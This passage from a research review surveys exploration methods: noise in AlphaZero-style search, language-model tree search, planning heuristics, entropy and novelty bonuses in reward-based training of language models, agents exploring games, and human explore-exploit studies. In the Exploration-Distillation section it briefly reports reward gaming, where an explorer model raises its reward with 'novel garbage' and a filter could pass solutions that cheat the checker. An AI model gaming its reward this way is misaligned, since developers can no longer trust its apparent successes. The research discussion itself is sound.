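Trudeau and Bowling argue that AlphaZero's randomness slows learning. Dirichlet noise distorts the visit shares that the network learns to copy, and the program learns its values from games in which it deliberately played some weaker moves. Their method, Go-Exploit, was inspired by Go-Explore and starts many practice games from archived positions. These positions provide variety, so the program should need less randomness in its moves.

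Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go, and at the end of training it scored 64% to 67% against AlphaZero in Go. This isn't strong evidence against root noise, because games that start in the middle are also shorter, so the program finished about twice as many for the same amount of training and had more results to learn from. The best settings for every version, including plain AlphaZero, still used Dirichlet noise, with ε between 0.1 and 0.25.

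In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) found that root noise helped even when added to the Gumbel method. He trained programs to play tic-tac-toe and checked their decisions against perfect play. Training with Dirichlet noise reduced bad decisions by a factor of about 3.6. He suggests that without the noise, a program may settle on one of several equally good moves for no reason, and then never learn what happens after the others.

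A larger change in the same study had a far larger effect. Unverzagt made the program play more randomly at the start of each training game, then switch to its best play at a random point. After 1,000 rounds of training, it made 0.8 bad decisions on average, compared with 340 without this change. A program that practises only good moves doesn't learn how to punish bad ones. Unverzagt was motivated by work in which an amateur-level strategy beat KataGo, a very strong Go program, by leading it into positions it never met in training. He doubts that random deviations would find those positions, though. Tic-tac-toe is also such a small game that gains this large may not carry over to other games.

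These results are compatible with the proof, because the proof covers only the choice of a move when the values are known. To learn accurate values, a program also needs experience of varied positions, and Gumbel noise may not supply enough. Danihelka and colleagues' own program learned better when it picked its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to their visit counts. So some extra randomness in training seems useful, but it's less clear whether it should come from root noise, random moves or varied starting positions.

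The case for noise is weaker once training is over. Unverzagt's program made about half as many bad decisions when it played without Gumbel noise. Danihelka and colleagues also switched the noise off for test games of Go, although leaving it on did no harm.

More exploration within the search isn't always useful either. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained an agent on small mazes and then moved the gaps in the walls. They set the search's exploration bonus to zero. A greedy search looks further along one path, so it reaches a blockage sooner. They also let the agent keep part of its search tree between moves and stopped it from imagining paths that went in circles. Each change alone helped only modestly, but together they made the agent almost optimal, even with short searches.

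### Searching through a language model's reasoning

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) applied the Gumbel method to mathematical reasoning. Each move in their tree is a line of text. A language model proposes several next lines, and a value network estimates how likely each is to lead to a correct answer. Their method, ReSCALE, needs no changes to the language model or the value network.

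They compared it with an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. The budgets are measured in tokens (words or parts of words) generated by the model, and the largest were 16,000 to 18,000 on GSM8K and 4,000 to 6,000 on Game24.

| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
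|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search got worse when it had more computing time. Ugadiarov and colleagues looked at its wrong answers and found that it had spent most of its visits on a few lines and neglected alternatives that might have been better. ReSCALE kept improving, but it had no advantage when computing time was short.

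Most of the gain came from sequential halving. In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 simulations, the full method scored 60.1%. Removing the halving lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by only 1.7, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The language model already samples its lines at random, so the noise probably adds less variety than it does in Go.

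Danihelka and colleagues found the opposite on Atari games. With 18 or fewer simulations, their program examined each candidate once and used no halving, yet it still learned from just two simulations. This makes sense because a very short search depends mostly on which moves it examines, while a longer one must also divide its time well among them.

The ReSCALE experiments used Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023 that the researchers first trained on each task. Current models do far better on GSM8K without a tree search, and the experiments don't show whether ReSCALE would help them on harder problems.

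### Random numbers in classical planning

Classical planning programs look for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, such as delivering a set of packages. They use a heuristic, a formula that estimates how many steps remain from any situation. Greedy best-first search always continues from the situation with the lowest estimate. If the estimates for one group of situations are misleadingly low, the program may search the whole group before looking anywhere else.

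In *Adding Exploration to Greedy Best-First Search*, Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer added a random whole number between 0 and a chosen maximum to each estimate. The program draws the number when it first generates a situation and keeps the same number while the situation is in the queue. They also tried epsilon-greedy choice of the next situation, with no noise in the estimates. They tested on 790 problems from planning competitions, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and averaged the results over ten runs.

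| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Greedy search | 526.9 |
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 514.6 |
| Random number from 0 to 64 | 577.2 |
| Random number from 0 to 256 | 558.7 |
| Random situation 20% of the time | 585.1 |

With the best noise level, the program solved 9.5% more problems than greedy search, but the effect varied widely between types of problem. With random numbers up to 256, it solved all 20 problems in one woodworking set, compared with 2.6 for greedy search. In a parking set, the average number solved fell from 14.4 to 0.2. With the smallest noise level, the program solved fewer problems overall than greedy search, and a drop from 30 to 7.4 in one set more than accounts for that loss.

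Epsilon-greedy search gained less on the problems where noise helped most, but it rarely did much harm except at very high settings, probably because it still follows the original estimates most of the time, whereas added noise can distort every comparison. Valenzano and colleagues suggest running several methods in turn on each problem. They estimate that the best combination would solve 22.5% more problems than greedy search in the same total time.

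## Exploration when language models are trained on rewards

Developers often train language models on mathematics or programming problems with verifiable rewards. A program scores the model's work by comparing its final answer with a known solution or by running its code on tests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which a correct final answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The plan is the whole written answer, which may run to thousands of tokens.

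A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, often 8 or 16, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
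4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become likelier and those of answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

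Nothing in these steps steers the model towards anything new. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. This is softmax choice with fresh noise at every token, which is called dithering. If the model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 answers and gives 16 answers each time the problem comes up, it has a 0.16% chance of finding the solution in one round and still only a 1.6% chance over ten rounds.

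Training also usually makes a solution less likely if the model happens not to sample it, whereas plan B kept its score while the agent ignored it. The model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so making the sampled successes more likely lowers the total probability of everything else.

### Why entropy falls

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are. For a single choice between tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

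H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. Researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens in the model's answers.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that without intervention, entropy consistently dropped early in training, and performance levelled off as entropy ran out. They trained eleven open models from four families, according to Leon Ericsson's blog summary (2025). After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

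The measurements fit a simple formula for the test score R:

R = −a × e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. If a is 10 and b is 50, the score is 23 at an entropy of 1, 33.5 at 0.5 and 39 at 0.1. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the score can't exceed 40. Cui and colleagues estimated the constants from the first 36 steps and used them to predict the scores for the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

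They also derived that entropy falls when the tokens the model already prefers have high advantages. Suppose a model uses method X 90% of the time and method Y 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. If X works and Y fails, training might shift the split to 95% and 5%, lowering entropy to 0.20. If Y works and X fails, the split might become 85% and 15%, raising entropy to 0.42. The model's preferred choices are usually right, so entropy mostly falls.

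The formula's close fit doesn't prove that low entropy holds a model back. A model that learns which answers are wrong has to stop giving them, which also lowers entropy. In the runs behind the formula, entropy and scores both changed during training, so we would expect a close fit whether or not one caused the other. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) raises the same question of cause and effect.

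Later comparisons suggest that entropy and performance are only loosely linked. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the seven-billion-parameter model it trained still solved 71% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 77% for the best method. Preserving more entropy didn't reliably improve results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reward-based training, describes low-entropy runs in which the model was usefully sharpening its answers. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the more entropy collapses, the less well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

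Token entropy reflects differences in wording as well as in method, so it can rise even while a model's range of methods shrinks. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO designed to preserve entropy. They measured entropy and the variety of methods on problems from AIME, an American math competition. After a long training run, entropy had risen from 0.237 to 0.265, but the number of distinct approaches per answer had fallen from 0.100 to 0.091.

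### New solutions or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The trained model can score higher than the base model when k is small but lower when k is large. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Training has raised its average pass@1 from 5.5% to 45% but lowered its average pass@256 from 96% to 50%.

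Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The reward-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

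Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K school math problems, and found that the base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. The results were the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because code has to pass every test.

Lost entropy is only part of the explanation. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. Base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' answers, which suggests that the base models could have produced those answers themselves, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise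 the whole pass@k curve.

Results from 2026 show that the narrowing isn't inevitable. In *Back to Basics*, Li, Goncharova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Ordinary GRPO raised its pass@1 from 23.6% to 37.6% but lowered pass@32 from 57.1% to 54.7%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. A modified version that gives less credit to answers the model was already confident about raised pass@1 to 43.3% and pass@32 to 68.5%. Even with plain DAPO, Punjwani and Goldblum's three models beat their base models by 0.8 to 3.6 points at 64 attempts.

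Few of these tests allow enough attempts to settle the question, since the base models in the earlier study sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also reports lasting gains for models of seven to nine billion parameters, but only for up to 16 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at 256 attempts, but its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the model's limits, so some of the new reasoning comes from the teacher, as in distillation. Punjwani and Goldblum also cite studies in which much longer training widened the range of problems models could solve, and others in which models built new skills by combining old ones.

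The cut-off at a few hundred attempts is arbitrary too. If a base model finds a solution once in a million attempts, it can write that solution, but a user would never see it. Training that made the solution common would, for practical purposes, be a discovery. Short runs of standard training on smaller models seem mostly to make solutions the base model already finds more frequent. The gains in *Back to Basics* came from a change in how training credits correct answers, so the algorithm causes at least part of the narrowing.

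### Entropy bonuses and long answers

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the policy's entropy to the quantity that training maximises. The bonus has little effect if β is too small, and the model starts to write nonsense if β is too large.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that long answers make a good β hard to find. The bonus acts at every token, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. If the bonus adds a 0.1% chance of a ruinous token at each position, a 100-token answer avoids such tokens 90% of the time, but an 8,000-token answer avoids them only 0.03% of the time.

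Hu, Zhang and colleagues also blame the size of the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B can choose among 152,064 tokens, but on average fewer than five have a probability above one in a million. The entropy formula puts its largest multiplier on the least likely tokens, and much of the pressure therefore falls on tokens that make no sense in context. This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because the actual adjustment to a token also shrinks as its probability falls. They accept that it is only a diagnostic, but in their experiments a β of 0.05 did destabilise training.

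Their alternative keeps the same randomness for a whole answer, much like the agents that hold one random guess for an episode. For half of the 16 answers to each problem, they add a line to the prompt with a random seed number from 1 to 10. Training rewards low entropy when the seed is known and, more weakly, high entropy without a seed. The model therefore learns to write confidently in a way that depends on the number. People use the model without seeds. Its average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were 2.9 to 4.0 points higher than GRPO's on three models, but only 0.2 points higher on Qwen2.5-7B.

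Other methods target particular tokens. Cui and colleagues found that a small share of tokens causes most of the fall in entropy. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page in a training library's documentation, reports average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the gains were about two points.

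Other groups have had mixed results with KL-Cov and Clip-Cov. Li and colleagues ran the original KL-Cov code on Qwen2.5-7B and got 27.8%, compared with 37.6% for GRPO, and some runs were unstable. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also found both methods about two points worse than GRPO on that model. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov had the best average among the larger models, but a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% on MATH500 to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them failed and there were no differences in reward to learn from. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) adds that such methods can suppress the tokens most useful for exploration.

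A simpler approach changes the limits on each update. Most of these algorithms stop pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, so a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets rare tokens in successful answers grow faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when rewards are random, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases raises it. Adjusting the two limits also prevented collapse and improved pass@k in ordinary mathematics training.

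*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a small bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens, such as "because" and "however", where an argument can change direction. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports that this often fails to prevent entropy collapse because it strengthens learning on the tokens where entropy changes fastest.

### Rewarding rare answers and rare methods

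Novelty bonuses reward a model for trying something different, but a designer has to decide what counts as different. Yang and colleagues warn that a model given a bonus for improbable tokens can collect it by writing incoherently.

Final answers are easier to count, so the trainer can record how often each one has come up for a problem and add a bonus that shrinks with the count, as in a bandit problem. Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Remi Munos proposed exploration based on final outcomes in 2025. But a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so most additional distinct answers are wrong. In one of Punjwani and Goldblum's experiments, a strong novelty bonus raised the number of distinct answers per AIME problem from about 9 to 24, while pass@k got worse. Counting answers also doesn't distinguish between correct solutions that reach the same answer by different methods.

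Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, therefore count methods. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and a larger language model sorts them into groups that use the same overall approach. The trainer then multiplies each answer's advantage by

1/f^α

where f is the number of answers in its group and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose the problem is to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Five answers correctly use the quadratic formula, one correctly factorises, and two fail, each with a different approach. Each correct answer starts with an advantage of 0.58. If α is 1, each answer that uses the formula keeps 0.12, while the one that factorises keeps 0.58. The two correct methods therefore get the same total credit, although the model used one of them five times as often.

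Hu, Wang and colleagues average pass@k over all values of k up to 256. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, this average was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary training and 0.335 with their method. On a harder benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, their method beat ordinary training but only matched the untrained model, as both scored 0.291.

Another test counted how many of the methods that people had published for 20 AIME problems appeared in the model's correct solutions. The trained model covered more of these methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods in 32 attempts, compared with two before training. This is more direct evidence of varied reasoning than entropy, though the sample is small. The training method needs a large model to judge every group of answers. It also measures rarity only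 among the eight answers to a single problem, so it doesn't account for what the model tried earlier in training.

Another approach trains for pass@k directly, without a bonus. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) credit each answer by how much it improves on the best of K − 1 others. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a correct answer receives credit only when all the others fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(K−1). With K at 8, a correct answer receives an average credit of 0.93 on a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.008 on one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model still rarely solves. Their version, which also reduces random variation in the updates, improved pass@256 by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B over an earlier method with the same aim.

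### Novelty inside the model

A language model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Texts with similar content tend to have similar hidden states, so a trainer can use them to judge whether an answer is new without asking another model. Punjwani and Goldblum tried three such measures:

- Random network distillation, the prediction-error bonus from Atari games, with hidden states in place of screens.
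- The average distance from the answer's hidden state to the 16 most similar among the last 4,096 correct answers.
- An elliptical bonus, adapted from work by Jens Tuyls and co-workers.

The elliptical bonus extends counting to things that never repeat exactly. If φ is the answer's hidden state, scaled to length 1, the bonus is

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

Here Σ starts as the identity matrix, and the trainer adds φφᵀ to it for every earlier correct answer. If N of those answers had exactly the same hidden state as the new one and no others had a similar one, the bonus is 1/√(1 + N), which is almost the same as the count bonus for bandits. If the new answer's hidden state is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, the bonus is 1.

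### Exploration-Distillation

Punjwani and Goldblum's main concern is what a novelty bonus does to the model that receives it. Many unusual answers fail, and a model that practises them can get worse at things the checker never tests. A mathematics checker would not notice if the model forgot most of Wikipedia. Their method, Exploration-Distillation, therefore gives the bonus to an explorer, a separate copy of the model that nobody will use afterwards. The explorer's reward for an answer is

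reward = correctness + λ × novelty (for correct answers only) + length penalty

Correctness is 1 or −1, novelty is never negative, and the length penalty is between −1 and 0 for answers close to the length limit. With λ at its usual value of 0.5, correct answers with novelties of 0.1 and 0.6 earn 1.05 and 1.3. Wrong answers get no novelty bonus, so they earn at most −1. When the researchers gave wrong answers the bonus too, the explorer could raise its reward by producing what they call "novel garbage".

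Each round has three steps:

1. The explorer starts as a copy of the current model and trains with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's solutions that are correct, finish within the length limit and don't repeat themselves in loops. It saves only the shortest one for each problem, and at most 500 in total.
3. A second copy, the student, learns to imitate the saved solutions and then trains on correctness alone.

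The student becomes the starting model for the next round. The full method runs several explorers in parallel and lowers λ from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

All methods had the same budget of 300 reinforcement-learning steps, each with 16 answers to each of 4 problems, or 19,200 answers in total. Exploration-Distillation used 200 of the steps for explorers and 100 for students, plus a short imitation stage outside this budget. Punjwani and Goldblum also ran DAPO for four times as many steps. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

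| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
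| Exploration-Distillation, full | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

A single round beat even the long DAPO run on every model. With more rounds, pass@64 rose further above the base model's, by 8 to 16 points, so the students' gains weren't limited to problems they already solved often. At this budget, the gains peaked at about three explorers and four rounds.

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the wording and final answers more varied but slightly lowered the mathematics scores. It also made the model modestly worse than before training on tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions, although the model had improved at mathematics. The students avoided these drops. Punjwani and Goldblum expect larger drops in longer runs, but they haven't tested this.

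The choice of novelty measure mattered less than the separation. On Qwen3-1.7B, the single-round average was 48.9% with random network distillation, 47.4% and 48.1% with the two alternatives, and 45.6% with DAPO. Removing either the filter or the student's own training lowered the AIME 2024 score from 52.8% to about 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%. Some of the gain probably does not come from novelty, because models can also improve by imitating their own filtered solutions.

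Separation doesn't protect the student completely. With λ set to 2, the student gave less varied answers than a model trained with plain DAPO. The filter also checks only the result, so it would pass a solution that cheated the checker. Explorers' reasoning tended to support their final answers less well than before, though the effect was mild by the last round.

### Agents that explore while acting

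All of these methods change a model's weights. A language-model agent can also explore while it works, keeping what it learns in its context or in written notes. Models from 2025 and earlier often kept choosing one option in bandit problems, but newer agents do much better in at least some unfamiliar settings.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a survival game, Castaway, that agents play five times with the same map. To escape, they have to learn the layout, recipes and dangers. An agent running GPT-6 Astra equalled the best human player's top score in every trial. One running Claude Opus 5 came within 1% of that score on average and usually peaked by its third game, whereas the human peaked in the fourth. But exploring Castaway is easier than exploring a bandit problem with random rewards, because the map doesn't change and one visit is enough to find out what a place contains. In the bandit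 problem, one failure of plan B is only weak evidence of its average reward.

The agents in Castaway still had a score to pursue, but those in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had no task or reward. The MIT researchers put 13 separate agents, each running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects, and it saw the island as a text list of positions and shapes. Every hour, the island and the model's context reset, and only the agent's own files carried over.

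The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. One noticed that a hard throw of the island's rock produced new blocks, and repeated the throw to confirm it. No novelty bonus caused this exploration, but the agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, so it wasn't entirely spontaneous.

Cloos and colleagues then compared these agents with 13 new agents on four tasks, giving each agent an hour per task. The new agents had the same model but empty notes.

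| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar scores | similar scores |

The agents stored what they learned in their notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of making blocks with the rock from one agent's files, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Without its notes on this trick, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the peak.

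Notes can also preserve mistakes, much as a low score keeps an agent away from a good plan. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders until the researchers deleted the claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one in 30 hours. It spent most of its time laying out pictures in blocks, choosing a new subject each hour. Despite this variety, it missed a basic skill that the other 12 agents found. A third had noted as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the peak.

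The experiment shows that free exploration works better than no experience. No group spent 30 hours practising set tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that free exploration works better than that kind of practice. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour, according to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026). Cloos and colleagues recommend free exploration only in closed simulations with full recording. They give a car on the road and a robot in a factory as examples of where an agent should not improvise.

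## What sets the amount of exploration

Every method so far has a setting for how much the agent explores, such as the noise scale, ε or the size of a bonus. The right value depends on how many choices the agent has left, because what it learns from a trial can improve only later choices.

### Two choices left, or two hundred

Suppose an agent knows that plan A gives a reward of 0.5 and starts out believing that plan B's average reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It tries B once, and B fails. By Bayes' rule, B's expected reward is now (successes + 1)/(tries + 2), or 1/3. One more trial of B therefore yields about 0.17 less reward on average than taking A.

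With two choices left, trying B gains nothing. A success would only raise B's expected reward to 2/4, equal to A's, so the last choice has an expected reward of 0.5 whether the trial succeeds or fails.

With 200 choices left, the agent can follow a successful trial of B with a second one, which loses nothing on average because the two plans now have the same expected reward. The chance of two successes in a row is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, and they raise B's expected reward to 0.6. The agent can then expect an extra 0.1 from each of the remaining 198 choices. The average gain is 19.8/6, or 3.3, against an average loss of 0.17 on the first trial. This simple strategy breaks even with 12 choices left. An agent that kept adjusting to later results could do better, but its average net gain could not exceed 8.3, the value of knowing B's true average reward from the start.

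Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, examine a rule that takes the number of remaining choices into account:

total = expected reward + (choices left − 1) × expected gain from one trial

The gain is how much one trial raises, on average, the expected reward of whichever plan then looks best. If the agent has never tried B, the gain is 0.083, because half the time B succeeds and its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The gain adds 0.083 to B's total with two choices left and 16.6 with 200.

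But once B has failed, no single result can put it ahead of A, so the gain is zero and an agent following the rule never returns to B, even with a million choices left. Edwards and colleagues also show that the rule can favour a plan that has a lower expected reward and a longer record than another, and is therefore worse both for earning reward and for learning.

The Gittins index avoids this second error. It scores each plan from its own record and allows for long runs of further trials. Always choosing the plan with the highest index is optimal when the choices never end and each reward counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. The index is hard to compute, but an approximation by Edwards and colleagues did well in simulations.

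None of these rules involves chance. A larger bonus for little-known plans is justified when the agent has longer left to act, but an agent that could do the full calculation would not need noise.

### The Horizon Task

People also explore more when they have more choices left, as Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) found in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma*. Their Horizon Task is a game with two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays 4 to 30 points more than the other on average, and each machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 8 points.

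The computer dictates the first four choices. In some games the player tries each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the other three times. The player then gets either one free choice or six, and the screen shows from the start how many. If people chose freely throughout, they would mostly try the machine that paid better, and the researchers couldn't separate an interest in the unknown from a response to payouts. The analysis covers only the first free choice, when the one-choice and six-choice games differ only in how many choices are left.

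The researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices. If the less familiar machine has so far paid d points more on average than the other, the person picks it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + bonus)/b))

This is softmax choice with noise scale b and a novelty bonus for the machine the player has tried only once. The full version also allows for a preference for the left or right machine.

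Both the bonus and the noise were higher in the longer games. Of 30 participants, 25 had a larger bonus with six choices left than with one, and 28 had more noise. With six choices left, people picked the less familiar machine half the time when its average was 8 points lower, so the bonus was worth about 8 points.

The bonus changed in the direction theory recommends but was larger than optimal. The noise is harder to explain, because a perfect player would have none. It may be an easy substitute for a difficult calculation, or it may limit the damage when a person's bonus is wrong. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers another explanation. In a simple strategy that adds up evidence, the growing totals make later choices less random, so a player in a long game can start out more random. Human noise in this task is therefore weak evidence that a machine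 able to calculate a good bonus should also add noise.

### Is the randomness real?

Choices that look like noise might follow a rule that researchers have missed. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of a diner who avoids a favourite restaurant after seeing a former partner go in. The choice looks random to anyone who doesn't know about the partner.

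Wang and Wilson had 65 students face the same choice twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If a person picks the lower-paying machine 30% of the time purely by chance, the two choices should differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). They should never differ if a fixed rule based on the payouts produces that 30%. The students' results fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that what the students saw in the game determined 14% of the variability, with a plausible range of 5% to 29%.

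They treat the 14% as a minimum because their simulations showed that the method underestimates this part. Correcting for that would raise it to roughly a quarter. The rest could still follow a rule based on something else, such as earlier games or where the person was looking.

In *Random Exploration is Random* (November 2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues searched for such a rule in pooled Horizon Task data from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. If the extra variability in longer games followed a rule that the simple formula misses, a flexible neural network should be able to learn it and predict choices almost as well with six left as with one.

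They trained seven kinds of network, from one with two hidden units to transformers. Each network received the four dictated choices, their payouts and the type of game, and predicted the first free choice in games it had not seen. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the networks.

| Method | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, same settings for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
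| Simple formula, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks that know who is playing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks, each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Networks that carry over earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

The networks that were given each player's identity found structure that the simple formula missed. This improved predictions by about two percentage points in both kinds of game, so the gap between the two kinds stayed at six points. The gap also appeared in people's first game, before practice could have changed their strategy. The first-game test is less informative about hidden rules, because the networks had little data and predicted worse than the simple formula.

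Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability is substantially random, but they accept that attention, boredom, fidgeting or eye movements, none of which they measured, might explain some of it. A machine designer does not need to settle this question. Computers normally produce random numbers with a deterministic program, and these numbers work as score noise because they are unrelated to the scores.

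Choices also became more predictable as the longer games went on, as expected if people explore less towards the end. But even the last choice was less predictable than the single choice in a short game. This may be partly an artefact, because the network used its own predictions of the earlier free choices instead of the person's actual choices.

People may be paying less attention to the payouts in longer games, rather than adding noise. Wang and Wilson found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the variability grew by about the same proportion in these games. Less attention to the payouts would produce this pattern, since halving their weight has the same effect on these choices as doubling the noise. Response times support this explanation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, found that the main change in longer games was a weaker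 reward signal relative to the noise. People's willingness to decide on less evidence played a much smaller part.

### Noradrenaline and birdsong

Drug experiments suggest that the brain controls different kinds of exploration separately. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to pick apples from one of three trees. Some choices included a tree clearly worse than the others. Epsilon-greedy choice would sometimes pick that tree, but softmax rarely would. The researchers use the term "value-free exploration" for random picks that ignore the scores.

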